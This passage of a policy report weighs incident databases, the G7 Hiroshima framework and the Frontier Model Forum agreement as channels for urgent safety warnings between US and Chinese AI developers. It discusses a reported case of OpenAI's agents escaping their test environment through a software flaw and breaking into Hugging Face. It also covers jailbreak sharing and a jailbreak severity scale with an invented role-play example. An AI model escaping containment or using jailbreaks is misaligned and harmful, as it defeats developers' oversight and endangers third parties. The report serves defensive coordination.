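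Uncertainty of this kind is normal. Paeth and colleagues point out that public sources often leave out technical details and the number of people harmed. Even the developer may lack the relevant facts if nobody kept the right logs. It may also be impossible to know for certain whether the harm would have happened without the AI system. Editors deal with this partly by using words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly". The database sets a low threshold for severity, so even an error in a court filing that a lawyer later corrected can qualify.

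Outside researchers have also added more detailed classifications to some of the incidents. One scheme classifies the technical causes of failures, labels each cause "known" or "potential", and records the passage and reasoning behind each label. Another, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harm, such as injury or financial loss, from intangible harm. Its annotators sometimes disagreed even after several rounds of clarifying the definitions. In 2024 each scheme covered only about a quarter of the incidents in the database, which suggests that careful classification takes a lot of work.

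### Could either database add a private intake?

Developers already have a reason not to give the AI Incident Database their own records. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, McGregor (2026) had hoped that companies would share incident data, but few have, and he blames the risk of lawsuits. A company that writes down what its AI did wrong creates a record that an opponent may later obtain through legal discovery, in which each party to a lawsuit can demand the other's documents. The fear has grown since March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while about 2,000 similar cases were pending. A private warning would add to the problem because an outside organisation would also hold a copy of the record.

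The organisation that runs the AI Incident Database could not promise to keep that copy from a court or government. Its *Privacy Policy* allows it to disclose personal information when the law requires it, or when it believes in good faith that disclosure is necessary to meet national security or law enforcement requirements. It may also disclose information to protect itself from legal liability. Users can submit reports as "Anonymous", but the site automatically logs their internet addresses. The organisation offers "commercially reasonable" security and cautions that email may not be secure. These terms are ordinary for a public website, but they would not satisfy a Chinese company that wanted to hide its identity from the American government, or an American company worried about a lawsuit.

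The OECD might be better protected against lawsuits, because intergovernmental organisations usually have some immunity from national courts. But its member governments direct its work, and two of the four co-chairs who oversaw the reporting framework came from American government bodies, the National Institute of Standards and Technology and the US AI Safety Institute. A Chinese developer would therefore have reason to wonder who could see its message.

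Even with better legal protection, both databases would need more staff. The AI Incident Database's two editors also have other work, and the OECD's monitor has no reviewers in its daily process. Staffing one post around the clock takes 168 hours a week, or more than four full-time employees before allowing for holidays. An on-call rota could meet a 48-hour deadline with fewer, but the team would probably need at least half a dozen people to include security engineers who could judge whether a reported flaw was real and people who could discuss it in both English and Chinese.

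The databases would also need a separate computer system for confidential warnings. A collection of unrepaired flaws in software that leading AI companies use would be an obvious target for state-backed hackers. The AI Incident Database's present system is designed for public access, and anyone can download the whole collection. *Funding the AIID* (McGregor, 2026) reports that users downloaded enough data in November 2025 to make nearly 80,000 complete copies. If an editor put a confidential warning in the wrong place, it could spread before anyone noticed.

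The database would probably struggle to pay for all this. McGregor describes a tight budget and hosting costs that rose sharply in December 2025 as traffic outgrew the free capacity of its servers. He doubts that charitable grants suit long-term maintenance and hopes instead for sponsorship from companies that help others comply with AI rules. Sponsors would get a say in the database's development and early, guaranteed access to its data. That offer suits a collection of public reports, but a relay could not sell early access to warnings about unrepaired flaws. It would need money from donors who did not expect to see the messages.

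The OECD has more secure funding but works slowly. Its expert group discussed the reporting framework at four meetings in 2024. A working party of government delegates and the Global Partnership on AI, an international body linked to the OECD, also discussed it, and the Partnership approved the text that December. This process suits a standard reporting form. Governments could also use it to set up a private service and then let the staff handle individual messages quickly, but the OECD's members would first have to agree to run a service for Chinese companies.

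McGregor's advice to governments is a more realistic starting point. He suggests they collect AI security incidents first, because the security community has decades of experience with disclosing flaws responsibly and the politics are easier than with other harms. The test message fits this category well. He also welcomes H.R. 9333, a bill in the US Congress that would define the kinds of incident and allow voluntary reporting at first. But under a national reporting system, the American authorities would still decide whether to tell anyone in China.

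Meeting these needs would effectively mean creating a new organisation with its own staff, computers, contracts and funding. Housing it inside either database would bring little advantage and some risk, since the existing staff are used to publishing everything.

### China's place in the two databases

China is not a member of the OECD, but it belongs to the G20, whose 2019 AI principles draw on the OECD's. The Chinese government has therefore already accepted some of the OECD's language on AI. Those principles are very general, however, and do not commit anyone to report incidents.

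Chinese experts seem to have had little part in the OECD's more detailed work. Perset and colleagues thank several dozen contributors to the reporting framework, and none has a Chinese affiliation. The list includes people from India, Brazil and Singapore, which are not OECD members either, so non-membership alone does not explain China's absence. Working through standards bodies may be more promising. McGregor credits the framework with starting work on incident standards at the International Organization for Standardization, which China belongs to. Chinese developers might find it easier to use a form that their own experts had helped revise.

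The AI Incident Database has no such barrier, since contributors don't need to be members of any organization. Its weakness is coverage. Atherton and McGregor list language and press freedom among the factors that determine which incidents reach the database. Both make Chinese cases less likely to be included, since the Chinese government controls the domestic press and the editors work mainly in English. Their guide tells editors to search for non-English sources when feasible, but two people can search only a limited number of them.

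The OECD's automated system can process far more news than the AI Incident Database. When it chooses the three articles for a summary, it considers each outlet's ranking in its own country, partly to represent different regions fairly. But this affects only how it describes incidents the press has already reported. The methodology gives no figures for Chinese-language coverage, so it is unclear how much better that coverage is than the database's. Neither is likely to contain much about failures inside Chinese laboratories, and an American developer should not take a lack of entries as a sign that there have been none.

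### The test message in each database

The OECD monitor does not currently accept direct submissions, so the sender of the test message would have to publish the warning and hope that journalists covered it. The monitor might then list it as a hazard one to four days later, but the flaw would already be public. If the OECD opened the monitor to direct submissions and used its own reporting form, the sender would have to give an affiliation and an email address.

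The sender could submit the warning to the AI Incident Database anonymously from either China or the United States. But an editor would look for a public source to support it and find none. The site also links to its queue of pending submissions, so other people might see the warning before an editor reads it.

Even if the sender solved this by publishing a short statement, the editors would probably not record an incident. Atherton and McGregor usually exclude errors that stay inside testing, and they treat a security flaw as an issue until an attacker uses it or it puts a real target in danger. An escape is a borderline case because the agents used the flaw, but only against their own developer. OpenAI's agents clearly caused an incident only when they broke into Hugging Face.

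The two databases do as follows on the seven tests:

| Test | OECD monitor | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Fails: anyone can read it, but developers cannot send to it | Passes: anyone can submit |
| Secrecy | Fails | Fails |
| Source protection | Fails: the planned form asks for the sender's affiliation | Partly passes: anonymous submission, but with logged internet addresses |
| Speed | Fails: one to four days after the event, and only if the press covers it | Fails: two editors and no deadline |
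| Delivery and reply | Fails | Fails: subscribers get email notices, but there is no route for questions to the sender |
| Limits on use | Fails | Fails |
| Acceptance by both governments | Untested for private messages | Untested for private messages |

More money could make the databases faster, but they fail the tests for secrecy and limits on use because their founders intended them to be open. Both are useful because anyone can read, copy and analyse their contents.

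### What a relay could reuse

A relay could adopt the OECD's definition of a hazard. Paeth and colleagues, who edit the AI Incident Database, announced in 2024 that they would align their "issues" with the OECD's "hazards", though the October 2026 guide still uses "issues". A relay should choose one term and fix its Chinese translation from the start, because mistaking a possible harm for an actual one could cause alarm in the other country.

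The AI Incident Database's distinction between a report and an incident is just as useful. If three developers warned a relay about program P, its staff could keep one record of the flaw with three reports attached, and send recipients a single warning. They could add corrections to the same record, so that recipients didn't mistake an update for a new danger. When the database's editors merge duplicate records, they keep the old number and redirect it to the remaining record. A relay should do the same, since recipients may have quoted the old number in their own files.

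The rule for variants would need to change, because it applies only when two incidents involve the same AI system, and agents from two different companies might escape through the same flaw. For a relay, grouping warnings by the affected software would often work better than grouping them by model.

A relay could also adopt the OECD's method of searching for similar summaries, which might help match a Chinese warning with an English one. But the OECD's system sends its text to OpenAI's models, and Chinese developers, Anthropic and Google would not want OpenAI to process their confidential warnings. The relay would have to run a model on its own computers instead.

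The labels "known" and "potential" would give senders of provisional warnings a simple way to separate what they have confirmed from what they suspect. In the test message, the escape would be labeled "known", while the claim that the same flaw puts other developers at risk might only be "potential". The sender could change the second label after learning more.

The multilingual work is less advanced. The AI Incident Database has a French version of its website, and McGregor counts its multilingual reporting tools among its achievements, but translated menus do not help much with an urgent technical message. The database's requirement that editors write titles and descriptions for readers unfamiliar with the local places, people or institutions may be more valuable. Warnings written this way would be easier to translate quickly. The relay would still need a rule for cases where the two versions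 differ. The licence for the OECD's form requires translators to state that only the original text is valid, and Chinese developers might object if the same rule made English the authoritative language of every warning.

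## Could the G7 Hiroshima reporting framework be extended to Chinese developers?

The G7's Hiroshima reporting framework collects its information from AI companies, which answer a questionnaire about how they manage risk, whereas the two databases rely mostly on what journalists and others have already published. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have taken part. The framework could not carry the test message, and companies based in China cannot currently join it. But a similar questionnaire in China could supply a list of whom to contact at each developer and how, which a relay needs.

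### From a code of conduct to a questionnaire

The G7 is a group of seven wealthy democracies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. In 2023, under Japan's presidency, it started the Hiroshima AI Process, which produced the voluntary *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems*. The code lists 11 actions, from testing models before release to labelling the content they generate.

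The G7 also promised to find ways to monitor whether organisations follow the code. In 2024 it gave this task to the OECD, which piloted a questionnaire that year and launched it in February 2025. The OECD's *The G7 Hiroshima AI Process* names the organisations that helped design the questionnaire, none of them Chinese. They include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI.

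An organisation fills in the questionnaire online and attests that its answers are accurate. The OECD estimated that the first version took three to four hours to complete. OECD staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, has answered every question and has provided working links, but not whether the answers are true. They then publish the answers in full under the organisation's name. The organisation has to report again within 12 months or the OECD may remove it from the list.

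The first version had seven sections:

- identifying and evaluating risks;
- managing risks and keeping information secure;
- public reporting on advanced AI systems;
- internal governance and incident management;
- ways of showing that content comes from an AI system;
- research and investment in safety;
- benefits to society.

In May 2026 the OECD launched version 2.0 of the framework, partly to attract smaller companies. It has more tick boxes and some new questions about AI agents. It also marks which questions suit companies that build models, companies that build applications on them, and companies that only use AI.

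### What the questions cover

Action 4 of the code concerns "responsible information sharing and reporting of incidents" among developers. The G7 says they should share, where appropriate, information including evaluation reports, security and safety risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards. This list covers most of the six kinds of message discussed earlier, including jailbreaks.

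Organisations listed under the framework's brand have to commit to the code, so several American developers have already accepted in principle that they should exchange this kind of information. Action 4 does not limit the exchange to companies from the same country. But the words "as appropriate" let each developer decide what to share, and the code does not specify a deadline or a channel for sharing it.

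The OECD's 2025 questionnaire, *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, included a question on whether an organisation used incident reports, "including reports shared by other organizations", to identify risks. A company could answer with just yes or no. In answer to other questions, it could describe how it shared information about vulnerabilities, incidents and misuse.

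The OECD's *Hiroshima AI Process Voluntary Reporting Framework V2.0* is more specific. A company states whether it can receive reports of risks, incidents or vulnerabilities from third parties, share them, or both. If it can, it then indicates:

- which groups can use these channels, such as "industry partners or industry fora", and whether they always have access or only when relevant;
- how outsiders can submit a report;
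- whether it shares information publicly, with regulators, or through partnerships with confidentiality agreements;
- what type of information it shares.

Later questions cover how a company decides to pass on a vulnerability and when it tells people outside about an incident.

None of these questions requires a company to describe a particular incident, so a company whose agents escaped ten times in a year could give the same answers as one whose agents never escaped.

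### Who has reported

By 30 November 2026 the OECD had published 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 from 2026. At least 15 organisations had reported in both years.

| Country | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Japan | 9 | 8 |
| United States | 7 | 7 |
| France | 0 | 10 |
| Canada | 2 | 4 |
| Germany | 2 | 1 |
| South Korea | 1 | 2 |
| India | 1 | 1 |
| Romania | 1 | 1 |
| Denmark, Israel and Luxembourg | 2 | 1 |
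| China | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI reported in both 2025 and 2026. Google reported in 2025, but it is unclear whether it has reported again. Amazon, which reported in October 2025, and Mistral AI both pledged in May 2026 to use the new version, but neither is named in the 2026 reports. Neither Meta, which helped design the questionnaire, nor xAI is named in either year's reports.

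Most participants are not frontier developers. They include RATP, which runs the Paris metro, and a South Korean preparatory school. This suits the OECD's aim of broad participation, but few of these organisations would need a warning about escaping agents. It matters more for a relay that the three leading American frontier developers have all answered the questionnaire at least once, while no Chinese company has.

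### What companies say about sharing incidents

*How are AI developers managing risks?* (Perset and Fialho Esposito, 2025) analysed 20 of the first reports for the OECD. It examined how organisations identify and manage risks rather than what has gone wrong. According to the OECD's summary, approaches to identifying risk were as varied as the organisations' concerns. Many organisations attacked their own systems to find weaknesses, and some used AI tools to help understand how their models behave. The OECD plans a second analysis, based on reports it received by 1 September 2026.

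A description of procedures may tell a competitor very little, as developers' publications elsewhere show. *Serious Incident Reporting & Government Notifications* (2025), a review by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, quotes Google DeepMind's safety policy. Under that policy, the company aims to share relevant information with "appropriate government authorities" if one of its models poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. The institute found no framework at the company for reporting serious incidents.

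Another developer quoted in the review describes its escalation thresholds, response leads and on-call staff. A competitor could learn from this that the developer has staff on call, but not how to contact them. Neither this statement nor Google DeepMind's includes a commitment to warn other developers. Google DeepMind's statement covers only warnings to governments about severe risks, so it would probably not apply to a flaw in a program for storing software packages.

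Version 2.0 may produce more useful answers because it has a separate question about how to submit a report. But a company can answer with a link to its public page for reporting software bugs. A warning sent there might wait behind hundreds of minor complaints.

### The test message

The framework has no form that an American developer could use to send the test message. The closest option is the space for further comments in the developer's annual report. But the OECD tells organisations not to include confidential information, and it would publish the warning with the developer's name. A Chinese developer could not submit a report.

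The warning would also arrive too late. The OECD published 31 of the 2026 reports on a single day, 2 October. It lists 16 of them, including Anthropic's, under the second quarter, which had ended three months earlier. The delay matters little for a description of a company's procedures, but if OpenAI had reported the Artifactory flaw this way in July, other developers would have read about it two months after JFrog repaired it.

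The framework therefore fails the tests for reach, secrecy, source protection and speed. It also fails on delivery and reply, because developers have no duty to read each other's reports and a sender could not answer questions in private, and on limits on use, because anyone can read what the OECD publishes. It is doubtful that both governments would accept the framework. American companies take part openly, but Beijing's attitude is untested because no Chinese company has taken part.

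Two of the OECD's rules could help with these problems, but only if the OECD already knows that something has happened. It can request an additional report between annual ones, and it can ask for supporting information that it does not publish. After the Hugging Face incident, for example, it could have asked OpenAI what other developers should learn from it. But the OECD would have to start the exchange, and a developer that has just discovered a flaw needs a channel it can use itself.

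### Would Beijing accept a G7 framework?

The eligibility rules are the first obstacle. An organisation must be based in a country that belongs to the OECD or the Global Partnership on AI, or that has formally adhered to the OECD's 2019 recommendation on AI. China is not an OECD member or one of the 46 Partnership members listed in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. Agence Europe's *OECD adopts recommendation on ethical dimension of artificial intelligence* (2019) reported that the United States signed the recommendation when it was adopted, but China did not. According to the OECD, eight non-member countries had adhered by December 2023, and China was not one of them.

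The simplest solution would be for China to adhere to the recommendation, as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore have done. That would make every developer based in China eligible. Joining the Partnership would be harder because existing members decide by consensus, so the United States could block it.

A Chinese company with a subsidiary in Singapore might already qualify for the framework through that subsidiary. But the report might cover only the subsidiary's practices, and the engineers who need the warning might work in Beijing or Hangzhou.

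Even if the rules changed, the G7 label would be a political problem. China has no seat in the G7 and no say over the code. Habuka and Socol de la Osa describe the code in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process* as part of a package from "the democratic leaders of the G7". Under the code, developers should not build or use AI in ways that "undermine democratic values". A Chinese company that joined would be publicly accepting this standard while its government requires its models to uphold core socialist values. The OECD could also remove the company from the list if its conduct did not match its report, which would embarrass both the company and Beijing.

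China also has its own alternative. In July, 29 countries, including Russia and Brazil, became founding members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization in Shanghai (Starr, 2026, *Five Asean countries join China-led AI group*). Chinese officials would have reason to prefer a questionnaire from an organisation they lead.

This objection is inferred from China's interests, since no Chinese official is known to have rejected the framework. There is also some evidence that the wording matters less than which organisation sponsors the framework. The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) also calls for respect for democratic values, yet China, as a G20 member, welcomed the principles drawn from it. Chinese developers might answer some of the Hiroshima questions if a different organisation asked them.

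### A parallel questionnaire in China

The best argument for building on the framework is that leading American developers already answer a common set of questions. At the time of the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Sara Hooker, then vice president of research at the Canadian developer Cohere, doubted how much voluntary commitments would achieve in the long term but saw value in "standardizing some of the questions to ask", according to MLex, a regulatory news service.

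A Chinese organisation could ask Chinese developers the same questions in Chinese and under its own name, without mentioning the G7 or asking anyone to endorse the code. Some Chinese developers have already signed voluntary safety commitments at home, so the idea of describing their practices would not be new to them. Only the few questions about receiving and sharing reports would have to match those in the G7 framework, with some additions for urgent warnings. The additions suggested below are based on the seven tests.

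| Question in version 2.0 | What a relay would also need to know |
|---|---|
| Can the company receive reports from third parties, share them, or both? | Whether it accepts reports from developers abroad |
| Which groups can use the channel, and is it always open to them? | When someone reads the messages, and in which languages |
| How can outsiders submit a report? | An encrypted route, and a second contact in case the first does not answer |
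| Does it share information under confidentiality agreements? | What terms it would accept for a warning from a competitor |
| What type of information does it share? | Which of the six kinds of message it is willing to send |
| When does it tell outsiders about a vulnerability or incident? | How soon after a discovery it decides whether to warn others |

The two sets of answers would form a directory. An American developer with the test message could look up whether Z.ai accepts warnings from abroad and on what terms, then send the message by another route. The directory would also show gaps before anyone built a relay. If most developers were willing to receive warnings but not to send them, the relay's designers would know to work on incentives before writing software.

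A common questionnaire would be useful even though many companies already post a security contact on their websites. A sender also needs to know whether the recipient will keep the message secret, who will read it and whether they can read English. Developers should settle these matters before an emergency, and the questionnaire gives every developer a reason to do so.

A directory of this kind would need different rules from the OECD's. Staff change jobs too often for annual updates, so companies would have to report changes as they happened. Publishing security staff's names and telephone numbers would invite fake warnings and attempts to trick them, so the public version could give general procedures while the relay's staff kept the personal details.

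Accepting answers without checking them, as the OECD does, would also be risky, because a company might describe a channel that nobody monitors. The relay's staff could check each channel by sending the developer a harmless, unannounced trial warning every few months and recording how long a person took to reply.

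## Could the Frontier Model Forum's sharing agreement include Chinese developers?

The Frontier Model Forum's agreement is the only one of the four arrangements through which competing AI developers already share private safety information. Its members have exchanged information about jailbreaks and other weaknesses in their models, under rules on how recipients may use it. But all the members are American, and some reportedly also use the Forum to track Chinese companies they accuse of copying their models.

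### Who belongs to the Forum

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Forum as a non-profit in 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. According to the Forum's *Our mission*, member companies fund it through fees, and their representatives make up its board.

Six is the best available figure for the Forum's current membership, though there is some doubt because its home page showed only the four founders' names in August 2026. That list was probably incomplete, since the page was also promoting a technical report from April 2025, when Amazon and Meta had already been members for almost a year. The Forum's May 2026 brief on information sharing listed all six members, as did its executive director, Chris Meserole, in testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives on 4 June (Meserole (2026), in *Testimony of Chris Meserole*). As of September 2026, the Forum's *Publications*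 page, which also lists its news, had an announcement that Amazon and Meta had joined but none of a departure.

The Forum includes the three leading American developers but not xAI or Nvidia, so a warning sent to every member would still miss part of the American industry.

### What members may share

The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, dated 28 March 2025, reports that every member had signed. The Forum had spent the previous year working with the members' technical experts and lawyers to define what they could share and how the law would protect them. The agreement is voluntary and covers three categories of information:

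- Vulnerabilities, weaknesses and exploitable flaws are ways to compromise a frontier model's safety, security or intended function. Examples include jailbreaks and data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful examples in the data that a model learns from.
- Threats are attempts to manipulate frontier models or gain unauthorised access to them. Members may share who the attackers might be, how they operate and what technical traces they leave.
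- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm to society. Examples include helping to develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and acting autonomously.

These categories clearly cover jailbreaks and findings about dangerous capabilities, two of the six kinds of message discussed earlier. A notice that an incident is under way would often count as a threat. Flaws in ordinary software fit less well because the agreement is for problems "unique to frontier AI". For example, OpenAI's agents escaped through Artifactory, a program that stores software packages for all kinds of companies.

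The sender of the test message could avoid this problem by reporting the escape as an example of model autonomy and mentioning the program as a detail. That seems a fair reading of the categories, but a cautious company might ask its lawyers first and lose a day of the 48 hours. A relay's rules should explicitly cover flaws in software that several developers use.

The Forum deliberately kept the scope narrow. It argues that well-defined categories bring together teams working on the same technical problem, while a vague mandate produces many messages of little value. This is a sensible precaution, since OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of incidents between them. Meserole likewise told Congress that sharing channels should focus on "signal rather than volume".

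### What recipients may do with it

Under the agreement, members may use what they receive for nine purposes. The table lists them as described in the Frontier Model Forum's May 2026 brief, and the last column shows how each one applies to the test message.

| Permitted use | What it allows | What a recipient of the test message could do |
|---|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve the detection of attacks and build profiles of attackers | Watch for outsiders exploiting the same flaw |
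| Safe development of models | Fix known safety gaps, for example with specially made training data | Train agents to stay inside their test environment |
| Incident response | Prepare procedures and countermeasures in advance | Plan how to shut down escaped agents |
| Model evaluations | Design tests of safety and security | Test whether its own agents try to escape |
| Safeguards | Strengthen defences against known attack methods | Limit which programs its agents can reach |
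| Safety research | Study safety and support independent evaluations | Study why agents look for ways out |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures | Require approval for risky tests |
| Monitoring and detection systems | Spot abnormal behaviour, misuse or unauthorised access | Set an alarm for unexpected connections |
| Vulnerability assessments | Find and repair weaknesses in its own systems | Disconnect or repair the program |

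The recipient could therefore do everything it needed to protect itself. The list would also help a relay because it rules out ordinary product development and attacks on other companies. A promise to use information "responsibly" would leave much more room for argument.

Most of the limits depend on the recipient's purpose, which outsiders can't easily check. An engineer who learns a training technique to close a safety gap will still know it when she works on the company's next product. The Forum has not publicly explained how it would detect a breach or what it would do about one. Suing a Chinese company that broke the rules might be slow and difficult, but excluding it could still be an effective punishment, because Chinese developers would probably receive more useful warnings than they sent.

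### How private is the exchange?

The Forum says its legal and technical systems keep the exchange secure and confidential, protect intellectual property and ensure compliance with antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. It gives few details of how they do this. Its *FMF Information Sharing* page describes the three categories and links to updates, but not to the agreement. The agreement is not on the Forum's list of publications either, and its text does not appear to be public.

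Private companies often keep their contracts confidential, so this is not suspicious. But a Chinese company considering whether to sign would need to know:

- whether it could hide its name from the other companies;
- whether it could choose who received a message;
- whether the Forum's staff would read the message and keep a copy;
- whether an American court or government agency could obtain that copy;
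- what would happen to its information if it left.

The Forum could answer these questions publicly without revealing anything that members had shared.

Its claim about antitrust compliance also needs some qualification, because Meserole told Congress in June 2026 that sharing within the industry depends on clear guidance about what antitrust and export control law allows. He said more guidance on distillation would be especially valuable. The existing legal arrangements may work well for jailbreaks but leave companies unsure what they can share about other subjects.

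### What has the agreement achieved?

The Forum first practised on less sensitive material. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks and OpenAI published reports on how people misused its models, the Forum helped notify researchers at the other companies. These exchanges tested whether messages reached the right people, using information that would have done little harm if it leaked.

By February 2026, members had used the agreement to share collections of jailbreaks, improved safety procedures and information about security flaws, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. The Forum also used the exchange to develop guidance and test data for "dual-use prompts", requests that could serve a harmless or a harmful purpose. For instance, a nurse or someone planning an attack might ask how a virus spreads.

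In May, the Forum reported that the first year of sharing had led to "concrete safety and security improvements" at its member companies. In his June testimony, Meserole described the sharing mechanism as a success but gave no figures for it. He also mentioned more than $10 million in funding for research and evaluations, which is a separate activity.

These statements leave out most of what a relay's designers would want to know. The Forum has not published how many messages members have exchanged, how quickly they arrived, or how often a member refused to share something. One company might supply most of the information while the others mainly read it. The Forum is also describing its own work, and the companies that fund the Forum have an interest in showing that voluntary cooperation succeeds.

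Even so, the collections of jailbreaks are meaningful evidence, because jailbreaks are among the harder things to share safely. If fierce competitors can exchange them under agreed rules, the obstacle to a wider relay is not simply that AI companies never trust each other with sensitive information.

The events of July would be a good test of the agreement's speed, because OpenAI knew then that its agents had used a flaw in Artifactory but had not yet named the program publicly. The Forum's reported results stop before July, so they do not show whether OpenAI privately warned the other five members. Even simple statistics would help, such as the number of warnings each quarter and the typical time recipients took to reply.

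### A common scale for jailbreaks

In November 2026 the Forum also released a draft Jailbreak Rating Framework, a method for scoring how dangerous a jailbreak is. Developers outside the Forum could use it too. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to rate software flaws. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft severity scale, which it worked on with its partners in Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected security specialists access to advanced AI for finding and fixing flaws.

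The Forum's framework gives a jailbreak four scores, each from 0 to 3. Kumari, in *Explained*, describes the four factors:

- Capability gain is what the jailbreak gets the model to do that it would otherwise refuse or be unable to do.
- Capability scope is how broad or powerful that ability is.
- Ease of deployment is how easily someone can use the jailbreak in practice.
- Ease of discovery is how easily other people could find and reproduce it.

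The first two scores concern severity and the other two concern likelihood. Capability gain also sets a floor and a ceiling for the overall rating, according to Ferreira. The ceiling should prevent a jailbreak that unlocks almost nothing from receiving a top rating just because it is easy to use.

Suppose a Chinese developer finds that a series of role-play messages makes its model write working attacks on a program that hospitals use for patient records. The developer might score the jailbreak as follows. The case and the reasons are invented.

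| Factor | Score | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 2 | The model produces attacks that would normally take a trained specialist |
| Capability scope | 1 | The jailbreak works for only one type of program |
| Ease of deployment | 3 | Anyone can copy the messages into a chat |
| Ease of discovery | 1 | The developer's testers took three weeks to find it |

If somebody then posted the messages online, ease of discovery would rise to 3 and the other scores would stay the same. The scores can also differ between models. An American model that is better at hacking might write attacks that few specialists could write, so its developer might give the same jailbreak a 3 for capability gain. Each recipient would need to test the jailbreak and score it again.

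A relay could put the sender's four scores at the top of a warning. Before receiving the jailbreak itself, the recipient could use the scores to judge how urgently to ask for more information. Numbers are also easier to translate than words such as "serious" or "severe", provided both sides apply the same definitions.

The draft covers only jailbreaks that get past a model's cybersecurity safeguards, so a developer could not use it to rate help with biological weapons. The draft also could not rate the test message, in which nobody tricked the agents into escaping. Version 1.0 is too new to rely on, and the Forum plans to try it on different jailbreaks before refining it. The Forum has invited public comments until 21 December 2026. Chinese developers could suggest changes or adopt the scale without signing the Forum's agreement.

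### The test message

An American member could send the test message to the other five today, if they accepted that it fell within the agreement's scope. A Chinese developer could send it only by asking a member to pass it on, which would mean revealing its identity to a competitor.

The table shows how the agreement does on the seven tests with its current members, and what would change if a few Chinese companies signed it.

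| Test | Among the six members | If a few Chinese companies signed |
|---|---|---|
| Reach | Fails: no Chinese developers | Partly passes: only companies that signed |
| Secrecy | Passes, by the Forum's own account | Uncertain: more recipients, under two governments |
| Source protection | Unknown, and only six possible senders | Weak for Chinese senders, since there would be so few |
| Speed | Unknown: no published deadline | Unknown, with added time for translation |
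| Delivery and reply | Probably passes: the exchange involves the relevant technical teams | Would need named contacts in China |
| Limits on use | Passes on paper: nine permitted uses | Harder to enforce |
| Acceptance by both governments | Fails: Washington is favourable, but Beijing has no part in it | Doubtful |

The Forum's agreement was designed to be private, so it comes closer than the databases or the Hiroshima framework to being able to carry confidential warnings between American and Chinese developers. But unlike those arrangements, it could give Chinese developers access to sensitive information about American models, so American members have more reason to exclude them.

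### How could a Chinese developer join?

One way to include Chinese developers would be to admit them to the Frontier Model Forum. A September 2024 version of the Forum's *Membership* page lists three broad criteria. A company must show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, have a record of commitment to safety, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work. None concerns nationality. DeepSeek or Alibaba could probably meet the first, although members might disagree about whether a model several months behind the best counts as frontier. The Forum's definition is somewhat broader than the most advanced current models.

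The second criterion leaves more room to refuse an applicant. Members could argue that a company accused of copying their models has not shown a commitment to safety. Representatives of the member companies oversee the Forum, so a Chinese applicant would in practice need the goodwill of its American rivals.

Signing only the sharing agreement would be simpler than joining the Forum. Meserole calls it a "side agreement", which suggests it is separate from membership. In February 2026, the Forum announced that it planned to pilot sharing with companies outside its membership, "starting with other frontier AI companies", and in May it repeated its aim of including other companies. This is the best evidence that the agreement could grow. A Chinese signatory would not have to join an American industry body or pay its fees, but it would probably have no seat on the board that oversees the rules.

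The Forum has not named the companies it is considering for the pilot, and nothing it has published suggests that any are Chinese. American or European developers would be much easier to start with. A successful pilot with xAI or Mistral would show that the agreement can work for non-members, but it would not solve the problems specific to sharing between American and Chinese companies.

If the Forum wanted to try sharing with Chinese developers, it could start as it did in its own first experiment, with information that a member is about to publish. For example, Anthropic could send a Chinese company's security team a description of a jailbreak two days before publishing it. A leak would reveal the jailbreak at most two days early. The companies would also learn whether anyone read the message, whether the translation was clear, and whether the recipient replied.

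### The dispute over distillation

The Forum has another use that makes Chinese participation difficult. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were using the Forum to share information about distillation, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google team up against unauthorized Chinese model copying*. The full report, published as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China*, relied partly on unnamed people familiar with the matter, who said the companies wanted to detect attempts to train competing models on their models' outputs in breach of their terms of service. OpenAI confirmed that it was taking part, while Google, Anthropic and the Forum declined to comment.

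Companies often use distillation legitimately, for instance to make smaller, cheaper versions of their own models. American developers object when competitors distill their models without permission, saying that they lose customers and that the copies often lack the originals' safeguards. Meserole testified that this could endanger American cybersecurity and critical infrastructure in two ways. Distillation could speed up foreign rivals' AI development, and groups linked to their governments could then use the improved models to target the United States. If those rivals release the copies openly, malicious users of any kind can exploit them too.

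The accusations have become more formal over time:

- In early 2025, Microsoft and OpenAI investigated whether DeepSeek had improperly obtained large amounts of data from OpenAI's models to build its R1 model.
- In February 2026, OpenAI told Congress that DeepSeek was still extracting results from American models and using increasingly sophisticated methods. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of similar conduct, and the Forum published a brief on the subject.
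- On 8 September 2026, three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, formally accused six Chinese companies. According to The Straits Times, the agencies added that this was likely done with "Chinese government awareness".

China rejected the agencies' accusation as groundless. It also threatened "countermeasures" if the United States tried to constrain Chinese AI models, according to Martindale's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026).

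Hindustan Times notes that the three American companies can measure large-scale requests for data from their own models but have not shown how much Chinese innovation depends on distillation. Proving who is responsible may also be difficult. Martindale points out that buyers can get other people's conversations with a model from third parties, which is harder to stop than direct requests.

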